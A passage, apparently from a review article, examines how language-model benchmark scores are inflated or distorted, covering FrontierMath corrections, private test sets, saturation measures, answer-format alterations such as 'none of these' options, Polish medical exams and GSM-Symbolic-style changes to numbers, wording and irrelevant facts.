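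In May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review then raised that share, and on 12 June Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. That left 338 problems, of which 12 are public.

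All the scores in the table come from the old version. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal, which makes a comparison between 28 problems and 20 even less reliable.

Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores jumped after the correction while the order of the leading models stayed the same. The rise is weak evidence against leaks, because a model that had memorized a wrong official answer would lose the point once the key was corrected, while a model that had solved the problem would gain it. But some answers could still have been memorized despite the overall rise, and correcting the wording of a problem would not test for memory in this way.

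### Humanity's Last Exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects and kept a further set private to check whether models were overfitting to the public ones.

The questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors competing for $500,000 in prizes. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and reviewers considered only the roughly 13,000 that several leading models had failed. A multiple-choice question qualified only if the models did no better than chance. Scale Labs says the private questions match the public ones in quality and difficulty. The match matters because questions that earlier models failed will be unusually hard for similar models, so a private set chosen without the same filter would look easier.

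This is close to the Kaggle design, and it could give a direct estimate of how much public scores are inflated. But Scale Labs says it publishes no results for the private set, so there are no such estimates to report. The top score on its public ranking is 54.8%, with a margin of about 2 points, and outsiders can't tell whether the same model would get 54% or 45% on the private questions.

The private set is also shrinking. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI's partner in the project, released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated edition of the exam. The organisers replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. This keeps the exam difficult, but the released questions can no longer serve as a check for overfitting.

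### The costs of secrecy

To test a company's model on a secret test set, an examiner usually has to send the full text of every question to the company's computers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the company could store the questions and, deliberately or not, train later models on them. The test set may therefore no longer be secret for the company's next model.

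The GSM1k team had this problem too. They believed companies did not usually train on such material, but they kept back a few finished problems that they never sent to anyone, in case the rest leaked. Sending the questions without the answers limits the damage, though a company could still pay experts or use its own best model to find the answers. The same applies to the 53 FrontierMath problems that OpenAI has without solutions.

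Secrecy also leaves fewer people to find mistakes, and it prevents a model's developer from disputing a wrong mark. FrontierMath's errors lasted for about a year and a half after the announcement. Humanity's Last Exam instead published its questions and paid people to report errors. Within months its organisers had removed faulty questions and ones that were easy to look up, which they found by comparing models with and without web search. Some errors remained, but anyone with the right expertise could look for them.

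Developers may also have unequal access to a secret test. OpenAI could study most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions, while Epoch could not show them to anyone else without OpenAI's permission. Even if OpenAI never trained a model on them, knowing what kinds of problems the test contains could guide its choices. A comparison between OpenAI's models and a rival's is therefore harder to trust than one between two companies that have seen none of the problems. An organisation that runs a private test can also have a conflict of interest without sharing questions, because it may sell other services to the developers it tests.

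Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They draw on economic models in which people being examined spread their effort more widely when the examiner hides the exact measure. Their main example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose publisher keeps the live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The proposal would address some of the objections about trust. It would not help outsiders find errors in the answer key, so a secret exam also needs independent reviewers who can see the questions.

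### Do private tests last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the survey mentioned earlier, classed nearly half of 60 text-based tests as saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. If public tests become useless because their questions leak, private tests should keep separating the best models for longer. The researchers warned test makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

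Their measure of saturation compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, saturation = exp(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. When the five models' scores are close together relative to SE, *R* is near 0 and saturation is near 1. The researchers count a saturation of 0.7 or more as high. They calculate SE as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*, so that a few very large tests do not dominate the results.

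That choice greatly affects the saturation score. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93% on 2,500 questions. With √2,500 = 50 questions in the formula, saturation is a high 0.84. With all 2,500, it is about 0.0001, because the 2-point gap is then much larger than the error. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, the order of the tests changed little, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends as much on the formula as on the tests.

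The finding about secrecy rests on only 4 private tests out of 60. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all such private tests that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%. A sample that small could easily miss a large benefit from secrecy, so the data do not justify the researchers' claim to have rejected the idea that secrecy helps. Age and size predicted saturation more consistently in their analysis, with older and smaller tests more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

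Saturation depends only on how close the top models' scores are to one another, so even a study with many more private tests would not reveal how much public scores are inflated. Real progress eventually saturates any fixed exam, public or private. If five models can each really solve 96% of a secret exam, it is saturated even though no score is inflated. If a leak raises one model from 70% to 85% on a public exam while its rivals stay at 70%, the exam looks less saturated than before, even though the top score is now 15 points too high.

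Measuring inflation requires scoring the same model on public and private questions drawn at random from one pool. The private set also has to be large. For a model that scores about 50%, reliably detecting 5 percentage points of inflation would take nearly 1,600 questions in each set, about thirty times the number of private questions in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3.

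## Changing the answer format

Researchers can keep each question, change only how the model has to answer it, and compare the model's results on the two forms of each question. They then don't have to write new questions and match their difficulty.

The table shows the usual alterations to the tank question, in which a 240-litre tank loses 15 litres a minute and the model must calculate when it is one-quarter full.

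| Alteration | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question, with (A) 4 (B) 8 (C) 12 (D) 16 | C |
| Reordered options | (A) 12 (B) 16 (C) 4 (D) 8 | A |
| More options | The original four, plus (E) 6 (F) 10 (G) 14 (H) 20 | C |
| Correct option replaced | (A) 4 (B) 8 (C) None of the answers is correct (D) 16 | C |
| Question hidden | Only the four original options | C |
| Several correct answers | Which are true? (1) The tank is half full after 8 minutes. (2) It is a quarter full after 12. (3) It is empty after 20. | 1 and 2 |
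| Options hidden (open answer) | The question alone | 12 |

If the correct answer to a question is 12, listed as option C, a model that has memorized the letter will fail when the options are reordered, but one that has memorized the number will still pass. The second model will also answer correctly when no options are given, and it may do well when "none of the answers is correct" replaces 12, because 12 is no longer listed. Most format changes therefore expose habits and guesswork better than they expose memorized answers.

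### Reordered options

*Selection bias* is a model's preference for certain option letters or positions, regardless of the options' content. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises two studies from 2023. Zheng and colleagues found this bias and identified the letters themselves as a main cause. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options could change accuracy by roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the test.

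Current models are much steadier. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5's score went from 98.8% to 98.7%. The score of a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, also changed little, from 56.7% to 57.5%, but 150 of its results changed from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right. Much of this is probably random variation between runs, since the model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 35% of the questions.

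A random shuffle can miss a letter preference because, when correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that favours A gains on some questions what it loses on others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, therefore put every correct MMLU answer under A, then under B, and so on. When models answered directly, the score gap between the best and worst letter was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 5.1 points and DeepSeek-V4's from 8.1 to 1.5. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points in English but was 20.8 in Chinese.

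Solved examples in the prompt can make the problem worse. Five of them raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points when it answered directly.

A steady score is weaker evidence against position bias when the model scores near the top of the scale, because a model that can answer nearly every question rarely defaults to a favourite letter. *Bits or permutations?* cites a July 2026 study by Tamba, who could detect position bias only in models scoring between about 60% and 95%.

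### Answering without the question

In 2024 Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave models the answer options from three tests without the questions. According to Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), the models scored higher in 11 of 12 cases than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. The three researchers found no evidence that memorization was the reason.

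Ovcharov repeated the test in 2026 on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, chose the right option 38.3% of the time without seeing the question. Ovcharov then removed the questions it could often answer this way, which left 8,128. Haiku's score on those fell to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, so filtering an exam with one model does not remove all the questions that a stronger model can answer from the options alone.

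A model that favours one letter can also score above 25% if the answer key uses that letter often. Ovcharov separated the two effects by placing the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks position *j* with probability *q*ⱼ. Its accuracy is *q*ⱼ when the correct option is in that position, and since the four probabilities sum to 1, its average accuracy over the positions is exactly 25%. Anything above that comes from the content of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a strong position preference, scoring 12.2% with the correct option first and 65.0% with it last, but it averaged 35.7%. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference and averaged 50.2%.

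One exam question shows how this is possible. It asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the civil code's wording, so someone who knows the code could choose it without reading the question.

The exam has been public since July 2024, so the models could also have remembered it. To test this, Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. The examiner made up the wording of that option, so nobody could derive it from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases. But it was no better at answering those questions blind than the other questions, so memory probably does not explain most of its score. However, *Does Question Really Matter?*, a study of other tests, found a strong correlation between contamination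 and success without the question. A blind score above chance can therefore come from a leak or from knowledge of the subject, depending on the exam.

A model's ability to answer from the options alone doesn't show that it ignores the question when it has one. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the filtered questions when it could read them. Nobody gave lawyers the options alone, so it is unclear whether the models used a shortcut that people lack.

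Scores also depend on how examiners write the options. On LEXam, another law exam, the same test gave scores at chance because every option, such as "i and iii", only referred to statements in the question.

### More options, or no correct one

Extra options lower a model's score only if they are plausible. In addition to the reading test described earlier, Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of five GPQA questions into lists of 20. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score without written reasoning fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. As a control, they built lists of the same length for the reading test but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. Every text model then scored at least as well as it had on the original questions, so the longer lists alone do not explain the lower scores. How researchers choose the extra options also matters. In Aristo's eight-option test, for example,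 they picked options to mislead the model.

Replacing the correct option leaves the number of options unchanged, so the guessing formula predicts no fall in score. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in questions from the medical test MedQA with "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 8.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 38.2, with four other models in between. The researchers concluded that the models relied on familiar answer patterns, because the questions still required the same clinical reasoning.

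Bedi and colleagues had only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's drop was a net loss of six correct answers. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. More important for other studies, the team began with 100 questions and kept only those for which a clinician confirmed that "none" was now right. Medical exams often ask for the best treatment or the most likely diagnosis. When the best option is removed, the second best may still be defensible, so a program that swaps options without this check will mark some sensible answers wrong.

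#### Liking or avoiding the phrase

A model can also tend to choose or avoid the phrase "None of these" regardless of whether it is correct. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested the phrase both as a wrong option and as the right one. On MMLU, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options), most models did slightly better when the phrase replaced a wrong option and much worse when it replaced the right one. Both results fit a tendency to avoid it. On the reasoning test MUSR, the pattern reversed, which fits a tendency to choose it. Kodavali and Singh note that their models favoured such phrases when a question had only two or three options.

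They tested only open models from 2023 and 2024, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current systems. The design is still useful because a researcher can try the phrase in both roles and see how much of a fall in score comes from the habit.

Eltahir and colleagues recorded both kinds of mistake in newer models. They removed the correct answer from two of every five questions about a passage and included "none of these" as an option on every question. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a different option on 10% of the questions that no longer had a correct answer, and chose "none of these" on 18% of the questions that still had one.

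#### Questions the model could already solve

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) distinguished failing to notice a missing answer from not knowing the subject. They removed the correct option from 1,118 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and warned of a penalty for choosing a wrong one. They then looked only at questions the model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test.

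GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of those questions, Gemini 3.0 Flash on 9.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. The models had answered the questions correctly three times, working step by step, so they probably didn't get them wrong for lack of knowledge. Gemini's rate rose to 31.2% when the instructions mentioned only the penalty, so part of what looks like poor reasoning may come from assuming that every exam question has an answer.

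Results also vary by subject. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions and similar models on lists of choices with every correct one removed, which made "None of the above" the right answer. GPT-6 Luna Decisions selected it for 79% of lists from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, but for only 17% of lists from European Court of Human Rights cases. These were not exam questions, but the difference suggests that a rate measured on one subject may not hold for another.

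### The Polish medical exams

The largest test of this kind, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026), covers several alterations. Its 38,431 five-option questions date from 2008 to 2026 and come from the final exams for medical and dental graduates, partly in official English versions, and from specialist exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. A program searched for patterns in the wording to decide which questions suited which alteration, and it covered 26,077 questions, or 68%.

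The researchers tested seven Polish, seven medical and seven general models. They did not include flagship commercial models such as Claude or GPT-5. Wherever the software allowed, they restricted the output to option letters or statement numbers, so the models could not write out their working.

The score of the best model, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. The table breaks down the model's results by alteration, giving each exam set equal weight.

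| Alteration | Polish, original | Polish, altered | English, original | English, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the true statements | 73.6% | 47.8% | 73.3% | 50.5% |
| Choose all correct options | 77.0% | 48.7% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| "None of the answers is correct" | 79.8% | 44.9% | 79.6% | 48.8% |
| Open answer | not reported | 62.3% | not reported | 65.0% |

The overall drops exclude the open questions because the researchers didn't report a separate score for those questions in their original form. Replacing the correct option lowered the score most, by about 35 points in Polish and 31 in English. The model did better on the open questions, where it had to answer without any options, than on these "none" questions. The comparison is rough because the rows use different questions, but it suggests that the model knew more than its "none" score reflects.

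Other models clearly tended to choose or avoid the "none" option. On the Polish medical final, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, below the 20% expected from blind guessing, so it must have been avoiding the right option. The average score of MediPhi-Instruct, a medical model, rose from 34% to 60% on the Polish exams but fell from 53% to 18% on the English ones. Lasik and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting towards the "none" option.

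Some of the drops in score may occur because models struggle with the required answer format. When Gemma-3-12B had to list the true statements, it scored 2.6% on the Polish medical final and 41.3% on the English version, although its original scores on the two versions were within about 5 points of each other.

The instructions can affect scores as much as altering the questions does. An earlier version of the test included the sample reply "Correct answer is B". After the researchers removed it and restricted the output, the average score of one medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8% to 55.8% on unaltered questions. They suspected that the sample had made models more likely to answer B. That can't fully explain the low score, because Meditron3-70B had scored only 2.6% on the English medical final, where always answering B would have earned roughly 20%. Most of its answers were probably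 in a form the scoring program couldn't read. The best model's average hardly changed (75.8% and 75.1%), so this problem doesn't explain the fall in its score.

#### Steady across years

Lasik and colleagues also checked whether the models had been trained on the exams. They found no consistent decline in scores on the original English questions from recent editions. Scores on the 2025 exams were often close to the 2020–2024 average, and scores on the 2026 exams did not stand out. A model's score can therefore stay steady on new test years and still fall sharply when the answer format changes.

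The comparison could have missed a modest leak. An English edition has about 175 questions on average, so for a model scoring 87%, chance alone can produce a difference of 7 points between two editions. The researchers did not correct for changes in difficulty. They also note that identical or similar questions return from year to year, so some questions in a new edition are not new.

The researchers ran two further checks. In the first, models had to pick a question's original wording from among reworded versions. For Qwen3.5-35B, the estimated contamination was about 9% for 2015, 6% for 2020 and 10% for 2026. They considered a leak of the 2026 edition impossible, so the 10% probably reflects the method's error. In the second, they searched the web for questions from autumn 2023. For the medical final, 36 of 194 pages contained both the question and its correct answer. For the specialist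 exam, no page did.

Together, these checks make large-scale memorization an unlikely cause of the high original scores. They do not rule it out for the medical final, where a search could find the answers to nearly a fifth of the questions.

#### How well the judge agreed with doctors

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the open answers. To check its marking, six medical experts marked samples of answers from four smaller models. After the researchers excluded unusable questions and one expert whose marks differed from the others', 743 answers remained. The experts accepted 220 of them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270.

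The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The measured value was 0.649. The experts accepted 29.6% of the answers and the judge accepted 36.3%, so chance agreement would be 55.6%, and the two must have agreed on about 84% of the answers. These figures also imply that the judge accepted roughly 83 answers that an expert rejected and rejected roughly 33 that an expert accepted. It would therefore have overstated these four models' combined score by nearly 7 points. The error for Qwen3.5-122B could be larger or smaller, since its answers were not in the sample.

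A senior physician then examined 71 cases in which one expert had contradicted seven model judges. In 14 of these cases, the model had added something wrong to an answer that addressed the question, and the experts rejected all 14. Model judges tended to accept such answers if they contained the expected information.

### What a person would lose

In another 20 of the 71 cases, the model had given a valid answer to a different reading of the question. The experts accepted 19 of these answers, whereas model judges usually rejected answers that didn't match the official key. Many of these cases came from the excluded expert, and without that expert there were 7 out of 43. Three of the questions had asked which statement was incorrect. They couldn't be answered as intended without the options, so the models reasonably made up false statements of their own.

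Removing the answer options sometimes removes information that a candidate needs, such as how specific the answer should be. Doctors would struggle with such questions too. The experts threw out 167 of the 1,110 answers sent to them for the main comparison because the question was unclear, invalid or outdated.

Requiring the exact set of true statements also makes an exam harder for anyone. One Polish question gives three statements about chemotherapy and offers these options: "1 and 2", "all three", "1 and 3", "only 2" and "only 3". A candidate who knows that statement 1 is true and statement 3 is false can choose "1 and 2" without knowing anything about statement 2. In the altered version, the candidate has to judge all three. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all three right 73% of the time, and all five right on a question with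 five statements 59% of the time.

The loss of lucky guesses explains less of the drop. Qwen3.5-122B scored 73.6% on the original Polish questions of this type. By the guessing formula, it knew 67.0% of the answers, so losing every lucky guess would account for only 6.6 of the 25.8 points it lost. But the formula doesn't account for partial knowledge, which can help rule out options, as in the chemotherapy question. Ruling out options this way is a legitimate exam technique that doctors also use.

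The "none" questions have the problem that Bedi and colleagues found with MedQA, where a clinician approved only 68 of the 100 altered questions. Lasik and colleagues selected their questions by wording patterns and describe no such review. If a similar share of the Polish questions still had a defensible option, faulty answer keys could account for much of the 35-point fall. The share may well be lower, since the exams differ.

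Lasik and colleagues are right that the original scores do not reliably measure medical competence, but the size of the drop does not measure how much the models relied on shortcuts. People might also score lower on the altered questions, and neither they nor Bedi and colleagues tested this. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* compared older models with medical physicists, but on an exam with shuffled options, the alteration least likely to make questions harder for people.

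#### A human control

A researcher could test doctors on the same questions in both formats. One group would answer half of the questions in the original form and the other half in the altered form, and a second group would get the halves swapped. Every question would then get a human score in both forms, without any doctor answering the same question twice.

Suppose doctors who average 77% on the original questions average 60% on the altered ones, while a model that also starts at 77% falls to 47%. The new format lowers the doctors' score by 17 points and the model's by 30, so the model's extra loss is 13 points. As with comparisons between test years, the doctors should start at about the same level as the model. If the doctors also fell to 47%, there would be no evidence of a weakness specific to the model.

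The doctors' answers would also reveal faulty questions. If several specialists chose the same remaining option instead of "none", a reviewer could check the answer key for that question. On open questions, the share of the doctors' answers that the judge accepted would show how high a competent candidate could score.

A human control would not show why the model's score drops more than people's scores do. The cause might be poor reasoning, a bias against choosing "none", or the ban on written working. Researchers could test for memorization by comparing the size of the drop across years. A model that had memorized option letters or familiar answer patterns from old papers should lose more on the altered 2015 questions than on the altered 2026 ones. The Polish collection is large enough for a first attempt, but Lasik and colleagues report the drops by exam, not by year.

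## Changing the content of the question

If researchers change only the answer format, the question may still be one the model saw in training. They can also change the question itself, usually in one of four ways. The table shows each way applied to the tank question, in which a 240-litre tank losing 15 litres a minute is one-quarter full after 12 minutes.

| Change | New version | Right answer | What a fall may mean |
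|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | A cistern with room for 240 litres is full. Someone drains it at 15 litres a minute. How long until a quarter of the water is left? | 12 | The model recognised the old text, or unusual wording puts it off |
| New numbers | The tank holds 400 litres and the pump removes 20 litres a minute | 15 | The model remembered the old answer, or it makes mistakes with larger numbers |
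| Irrelevant fact | The original, plus "A second tank next to it holds 90 litres" | 12 | The model uses every number it finds, or it took the fact for a hint |
| Different method | The pump removes 15% of the remaining water each minute. After how many whole minutes is the tank first less than one-quarter full? | 9 | The model follows the familiar method, or the new question is harder |

In the last version, the familiar method gives the wrong answer. It takes 15% of 240, which is 36 litres, and divides 180 by 36 to get 5 minutes. But the pump removes less water each minute, so 27% of the water is left after eight minutes and 23% after nine.

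### New numbers in old questions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. Each template replaces the question's names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and sets conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. A program fills in the variables and calculates the new answer. The researchers made 50 versions of each question, creating 50 exams of 100 questions. They read ten versions from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

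Twenty-two of 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The table shows five of them, along with their scores after the researchers added an irrelevant fact to each question.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
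| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the questions had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also proposed that models imitate solution steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

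#### How many of the falls exceed sampling error

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most of the drops in score were significant, using a test that treats the original score as exact. But the original score comes from only 100 questions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, allowed for error in both scores and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues later accepted that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but wrote that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

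Two of those four significant results, the largest fall (Gemma 7B) and the only rise (Llama 3 8B), may be due to copying errors in the published scores. Gemma 7B scored 50% on the original questions and its instruction-tuned version scored 33%, but both are listed with the same average (25.6%) and the same spread on the new versions. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share an average on the new versions.

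The reanalysis also treated the originals and their variants as unrelated questions, so it could miss real drops in score. The 50 exams allow a more direct check. Each contains one version of every question, so the spread of their scores shows how much a score varies with the choice of names and numbers alone. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 3.0 points. Its score on the original questions was 7.9 points above the average, or 2.6 standard deviations, which would rarely happen if the originals were another such version. For Phi-3.5-mini, the gap was 1.7 standard deviations, which is not unusual.

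Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their regression gave each question its own difficulty, which grouped each original with its variants, and they estimated the error by resampling whole templates. Eight models showed a significant change, whereas about one would by chance, given a 5% risk of a false alarm for each model. The other twelve may still have lost a few points, since 100 questions are too few to reveal a small drop.

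#### Larger numbers

The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. In one example from ICLR Blogposts, a child has 62 toys in the original question, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500. The reanalysis used a separate test of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

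Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in every question by adding up their logarithms:

number load = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

The tank question has a load of log 240 + log 15 = 2.38 + 1.18 = 3.56. With 400 litres and 20 litres a minute, the load rises to 3.90. When the regression controlled for load, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the new versions tend to have higher loads, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

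The researchers also tried four other prompts. The score of one small model, Phi-2, no longer fell when it wrote a short program to do the calculations, which suggests that arithmetic mistakes had caused the fall. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, large numbers did not explain the fall, and the researchers found no cause other than patterns learned in training, so these two models are the best candidates for memorization. But their scores fell only with the standard prompt, so they may just be sensitive to the prompt's format.

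All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Among the stronger models in the original study, GPT-4o lost 0.1 points and o1-mini gained 1.5, so there is almost no drop to explain.

### New wording and typing errors

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 questions in several ways, each at up to five levels of severity. A language model wrote the altered questions. Automatic checks, some done by other language models, tested them for changes in the numbers or the meaning and rejected 21% of them.

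The table shows results for two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for the older GPT-4o mini. In the altered columns, questions with larger changes carry more weight in the score.

| Model | Original | New wording | Typing errors | Irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 68.3% |

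The two newer models' scores hardly changed, so they probably did not depend on the exact text of these questions. They could still have learned the solutions from leaked copies.

Typing errors did much more harm in a study that included a newer model. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one error in each of 10% of the words in GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense. They either replaced a character with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent characters. With keyboard errors, GPT-5.4's average over the four tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. When the model reasoned at length before answering, the average fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Swapped characters lowered the average by 5.0 points without this reasoning and 8.7 points with it.

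Filler words such as "um" had almost no effect in the smaller models that the researchers examined most closely, so the extra length of the text is not the cause. Misspelled words break up into unusual tokens, and the researchers found that these draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question.

The two studies may disagree partly because they treated numbers differently. Golsefid's checks required every number to stay the same, while Zhu and colleagues found that most failures on GSM8K involved altered numbers. If an error turns 15 litres into 51, the answer key no longer matches the question, and no reader could tell. This cannot explain the drops on the other three tests, where numbers matter less. Zhu and colleagues say human readers can easily see past the errors, which is plausible for most single misspellings, but they did not test this on people.

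### An irrelevant fact

Adding irrelevant facts to questions caused by far the largest falls in scores in the GSM-Symbolic study. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but the model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 60 points on such questions, and a post in ICLR Blogposts confirmed that every model's fall was significant.

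Models may use irrelevant facts because a reader could reasonably assume that a fact in a school problem is there for a purpose. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant facts, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new additions for 945 questions. The models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added fact was irrelevant and approved only 117. In one rejected addition, reviewers later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. On the approved questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

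Ambiguous additions therefore probably explain much of the fall in current models. However, the filter may have made the test too easy. GPT-5.5 approved the facts that a language model could readily identify as irrelevant, which are the least likely to mislead another language model. A set of 117 questions could also miss a fall of a few points. Ambiguity also does not easily explain some of the original mistakes. One question asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies, gave today's prices, and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview gave a total based on last year's prices.

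#### The economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) added irrelevant facts to harder problems. Its exam consists of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer, that have never been public in their current form. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem with a red herring, an irrelevant passage of typically 37 words that leaves the answer unchanged. The models received each version with and without a request for a complete explanation.

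Thirty-eight models answered all four forms of every problem five times, giving 45,402 usable answers. Another language model, Grok 4.3, marked most of them, and a second model's marks matched Grok's on 97.6% of a sample.

The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points (95% interval about 7 to 18 points, allowing for grouping by model and by problem). Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the drop caused by the red herring. Most models now have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and the table groups the models by whether they used it.

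| Models | Without red herring | With red herring | Fall in points | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| 16 with a reasoning mode that was off | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| 5 with no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that the ability to reason gives no protection. The drops in points support this, since they differ by well under the margin of error. But the models with no reasoning mode had fewer right answers to begin with and lost almost twice as large a share of them. That group has only five models, too few to establish whether reasoning helps.

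The title's claim that models were "more confident" is based on difficulty ratings. In a separate conversation, Akimitsu asked each model to rate every version from 1 to 10 for difficulty without solving it. The models rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average. The 95% interval runs from 0.38 points easier to 0.02 points harder, so the difference could be due to chance. The ratings also measure confidence only indirectly, because the models never estimated how likely their own answers were to be right.

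The red herring lowered scores most on problems that models had rated as easy. Scores fell by 17.6 points in the quarter with the lowest difficulty ratings and by 6.1 points in the quarter with the highest. Part of this difference arose because 42% of the cases in the highest-rated quarter were problems that the model had never solved even without the red herring, so its score on them could not fall. When Akimitsu left such cases out of all four quarters, the trend weakened and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

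Since the problems had never been public, the models could not have memorized them from a leak. The result is good evidence that an irrelevant passage can lower a model's score by many points without any contamination. It is weaker evidence of bad reasoning, because Akimitsu reports no results from economics students, who might also have mistaken some of the passages for part of the problem.

### A change that requires a different method

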